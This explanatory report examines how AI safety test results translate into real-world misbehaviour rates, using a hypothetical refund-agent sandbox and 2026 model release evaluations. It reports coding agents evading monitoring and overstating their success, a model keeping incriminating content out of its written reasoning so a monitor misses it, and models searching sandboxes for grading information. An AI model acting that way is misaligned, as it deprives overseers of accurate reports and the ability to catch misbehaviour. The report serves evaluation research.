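real rate per 100,000 ≈ 3.9 × (test rate in percent)^0.40

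GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of these prompts, so the forecast was about 12 per 100,000. The real rate was 13.7.

| Content | Test failures, three earlier models | Real rates, same models (per 100,000) | GPT-5.4 test failures | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.1%, 14.5%, 9.1% | 7.7, 11.3, 11.4 | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 5.4%, 6.6%, 3.9% | 69.4, 53.0, 88.7 | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 |
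| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4%, 16.3%, 7.7% | 31.0, 23.6, 13.2 | 0% | 0.7 | 11.4 |

The formula can barely be checked when its two parameters are fitted to three models, because a line can pass through any two points and only the third can show a poor fit. In the sexual content row, the models that failed more prompts happened to produce less sexual content in real use, so the fitted a is about −0.96 and a worse test result lowers the forecast. GPT-5.4 failed slightly more prompts than any of the earlier models, so its forecast was low, and its real rate was twice the forecast.

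The fit would have looked excellent before release, with a correlation of −0.99 across the three models on the log scale. Three unrelated points would lie this close to a line about 1 time in 10, so a developer that fits nine such formulas should expect about one to look this good by chance.

Fixing *a* at 1 would have ruled out the backwards slope and raised the forecast for sexual content to about 89, but it would also have made six of the nine forecasts worse.

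Williams and colleagues' smoothing method in effect counts zero failures as half a failure, because zero has no logarithm. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing therefore depends on how many prompts OpenAI used. With twice as many prompts and still no failures, the forecast would have been about 0.4 instead of 0.7.

Across the nine kinds of content, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.9. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's real rates was wrong by a factor of 1.4. For this release, the test results added nothing useful to what OpenAI already knew from real use, but one release is too little evidence to reject the method.

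### What makes a calibration expire

Suppose the retailer's sandbox has always shown twice the shop's rate. Several ordinary changes could break that ratio.

- A new scaffold stops the agent retrying payments that have timed out. This prevents second refunds in the shop but changes nothing in a sandbox where payments never time out.
- The agent gets a tool for issuing store credit, which gives it a way to break the rules that no earlier agent had.
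- Someone posts a story online that reliably persuades the agent to pay. The shop's rate rises, while the invented customers behave as before.
- The supplier trains its next model on the sandbox's tasks. The sandbox rate falls from 20 per 10,000 to 2 and the shop's rate only from 10 to 9, but the old ratio gives a forecast of 1.

*AgentEval* (2026) reports that after an agent's first month in production, 34% of its failures were "parameter hallucination" errors, a type of failure the initial metrics had not captured. A conversion factor can't correct for failures that the test doesn't count.

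To limit training on the test, *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) recommends letting agents see the requirements while restricting access to the test cases, the reference answers and any details of the checker that an agent could exploit. It also calls for independent requalification when the requirements change.

Deployment rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT varied within each release and between releases. In the median category, the rate varied more within one release than between adjacent ones. In the categories that varied most, the rate varied more between releases, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

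This comparison is confounded because OpenAI updated its instructions to the models and made other adjustments during the releases, so users weren't talking to exactly the same system throughout. Sampling noise probably affected it too. The GPT-5.1 data contain about 50,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear five times on average, and three cases one week and eight the next would not be unusual.

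A developer should record which weeks its deployment rates come from. A correction to sandbox scores based on real conversations from launch week may already be wrong three months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Validating the refund sandbox

Suppose the retailer has used four agents and is considering a fifth. It could validate its sandbox in seven steps.

1. State the claim. In its first three months, the new agent will pay forbidden refunds in fewer than 10 of every 10,000 requests.
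2. Choose the criterion. A refund counts when money leaves the retailer's account, and staff wait 60 days before classifying it, so that they can open any returned parcels.
3. Fix the margin. The retailer will release the agent only if the whole 95% interval for its forecast lies below 10.
4. Run matched tasks in both settings. The retailer rebuilds a random sample of real requests in the sandbox and runs the four old agents on them. It compares the results with each agent's record on the same kinds of request in the shop, using 200,000 requests per agent in each setting.
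5. Estimate the offset and the interaction from these pairs.
6. Publish the forecast, with its interval, before release.
7. Check the forecast against the criterion after release, and add the result to the calibration data whether or not it was right.

The criterion has to be exact because similar-sounding measures can give very different rates. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in about 0.06% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and severe overstatement of success in about 2%. The models, users and definitions all differ, so the rates from one study can't be used to check those from the other.

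The table gives invented results for step 4, in forbidden refunds per 10,000 requests.

| Agent | Sandbox | Shop | Shop ÷ sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Second | 24 | 15 | 0.63 |
| Third | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| New | 8 | unknown | unknown |

On a log scale, the average ratio of 0.5 gives the offset, and the scatter around it reflects the interaction and sampling error. The forecast for the new agent is 0.5 × 8 = 4 per 10,000. To get the 95% interval, the retailer multiplies and divides the forecast by

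exp(t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here n is the number of past agents (4), s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of their ratios (0.18), and t is the Student's t value for four observations (3.18). The result is a factor of 1.9, so the interval runs from 2.1 to 7.6 and the agent passes.

The highest sandbox rate that would pass is about 10 per 10,000, the same as the limit for the shop. The retailer knows that its sandbox overstates the problem twofold, which would normally justify a higher limit in the sandbox, but with only four past agents, the uncertainty is large enough to cancel the increase.

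If the retailer were choosing between two new agents, the conversion factor would cancel, but the scatter would still matter. For the retailer to be 95% confident that the agent with the lower sandbox rate would also have the lower deployment rate, the two sandbox rates would have to differ by a factor of about 2.3.

Suppose the new agent then pays 180 forbidden refunds in its first 200,000 real requests, or 9 per 10,000. This rate is just below the limit but outside the forecast interval. Staff can read the 180 cases and may find that most involve a tool the sandbox imitates badly.

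The retailer also has to include the new ratio, 1.13, with the other four. The interval for the next forecast then widens from a factor of 1.9 to a factor of 3.3, and the highest sandbox rate that passes falls from about 10 to about 5. If the retailer left out the miss as a fluke, its limit would be about twice as high as the evidence supports.

### Scores that guide and scores that certify

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a score. A score used as a compass helps developers decide which changes improve a system, while one used as a certificate is meant to justify trusting the system in use. Educational evaluators have called these formative and summative evaluation since the 1960s.

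Who is harmed by a misleading sandbox score depends on how the score is used. A developer who uses it to guide training usually loses a training cycle, but when it leads to an agent being wrongly certified, the harm falls on users who had no part in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

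Koyejo argues that regulators have the hardest task. A company can run a pilot before it commits. Regulators often have to rely on pre-release evidence or act after the harm has occurred, and companies will optimise against whatever standard the rules set.

A compass usually needs only relative validity, while a certificate usually needs absolute validity. There are exceptions. A retailer choosing between suppliers is an outsider but needs only a ranking, and a developer may set itself an internal pass mark. Koyejo mainly warns against moving a number from one use to another without new evidence. For example, if the retailer's engineers keep a new set of instructions because it cut the sandbox rate from 15 to 5, a manager can't quote the 5 to the board as the expected rate in the shop.

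OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly lists the evaluations OpenAI used to assess its capability thresholds separately from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results the decision rests on, and so which ones need the strongest evidence.

A company can also certify an agent together with the people who check its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit cases, which involved questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule determined which cases a clinician should review. The researchers picked the cheapest rule that reached a target accuracy, then tested it unchanged on held-back cases.

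GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital with 10,000 audits would therefore have to review 960 more with GPT-5.4, despite its slightly higher score. The held-out cases came from the same collection as the rest, so a hospital with different records would need to repeat the check.

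### Two release decisions from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim needs only relative validity. Part of the evidence comes from the simulation of OpenAI staff's coding tasks, in which the monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol.

Errors that affect both models equally cancel in this comparison, but the monitor's errors might not affect them equally. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, it may detect a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor detected Astra's cases less than half as often as Sol's. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade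 monitoring. It is therefore plausible that Astra misbehaves less than Sol, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

Ranking better than Sol doesn't show that Astra is safe enough. OpenAI also requires models of this class to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. Passing depends on a model's absolute level of alignment, which a comparison with Sol can't establish. OpenAI has added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which could help OpenAI catch what the tests missed.

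Reflection, an American AI company, used an explicitly relative standard for releasing Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company had to ensure that the release would add no risk beyond what already existed. It rated Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", partly because Beam did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

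Much of the evidence is consistent with that claim. Reflection ran 13 models on the same biology tests. Beam came first on knowledge of human pathogens, with a lead of 0.3 percentage points, but eighth on two broader tests and eleventh on two agentic tasks. The exact ranks are uncertain, but the claim requires only that Beam fall within the existing range. Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched the sandbox for grading information more than the others did, which is one possible source of interaction. Reflection found that none of the searches gave a model an unintended advantage.

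Reflection also gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant.

It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion about the absolute amount of help, because everyone had a model and there was no group without one for comparison. The groups were also so small that even if all ten people in one had failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

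If a relative standard allows each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a long series of releases can also pass every comparison while the total risk keeps rising. Reflection can't recall Beam's weights once people have downloaded them, so a check after release could reveal a mistake that the company couldn't undo.

### The case for using imperfect tests

A developer has to decide what to release with or without a sandbox test, so even a moderately accurate ranking is useful. OpenAI's replays correctly predicted 20 of 27 rises and falls in misbehaviour, or 74%. Suppose a sandbox picks the better of two agents 74% of the time, and the agents would pay 10 and 20 forbidden refunds per 10,000 requests in deployment. A retailer that follows the sandbox would average 12.6 forbidden refunds per 10,000 requests, compared with 15 if it chose at random. Over a million requests, that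 prevents about 240 forbidden refunds.

Waiting for a better test also costs money. If the retailer's human staff pay 12 forbidden refunds per 10,000 requests and the new agent is forecast to pay 4, the retailer will pay about 80 extra forbidden refunds for every 100,000 requests the staff handle during the delay. Even at 7.6, the top of its forecast interval, the agent would pay fewer than the staff.

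A bad result often justifies action without calibration. If the agent empties the test account in the sandbox, the retailer can hold it back without knowing exactly how often it would do the same in the shop. A good result deserves more suspicion, particularly if the supplier knows the sandbox and gets paid when its model passes.

These arguments are strongest when mistakes are small and the retailer can reverse its decision. It could give the new agent 10,000 real requests with a refund limit of $50. At the top of the forecast interval, the agent would pay about eight forbidden refunds, costing at most $400. In return, the retailer would get its first measurement of the new agent with real customers.
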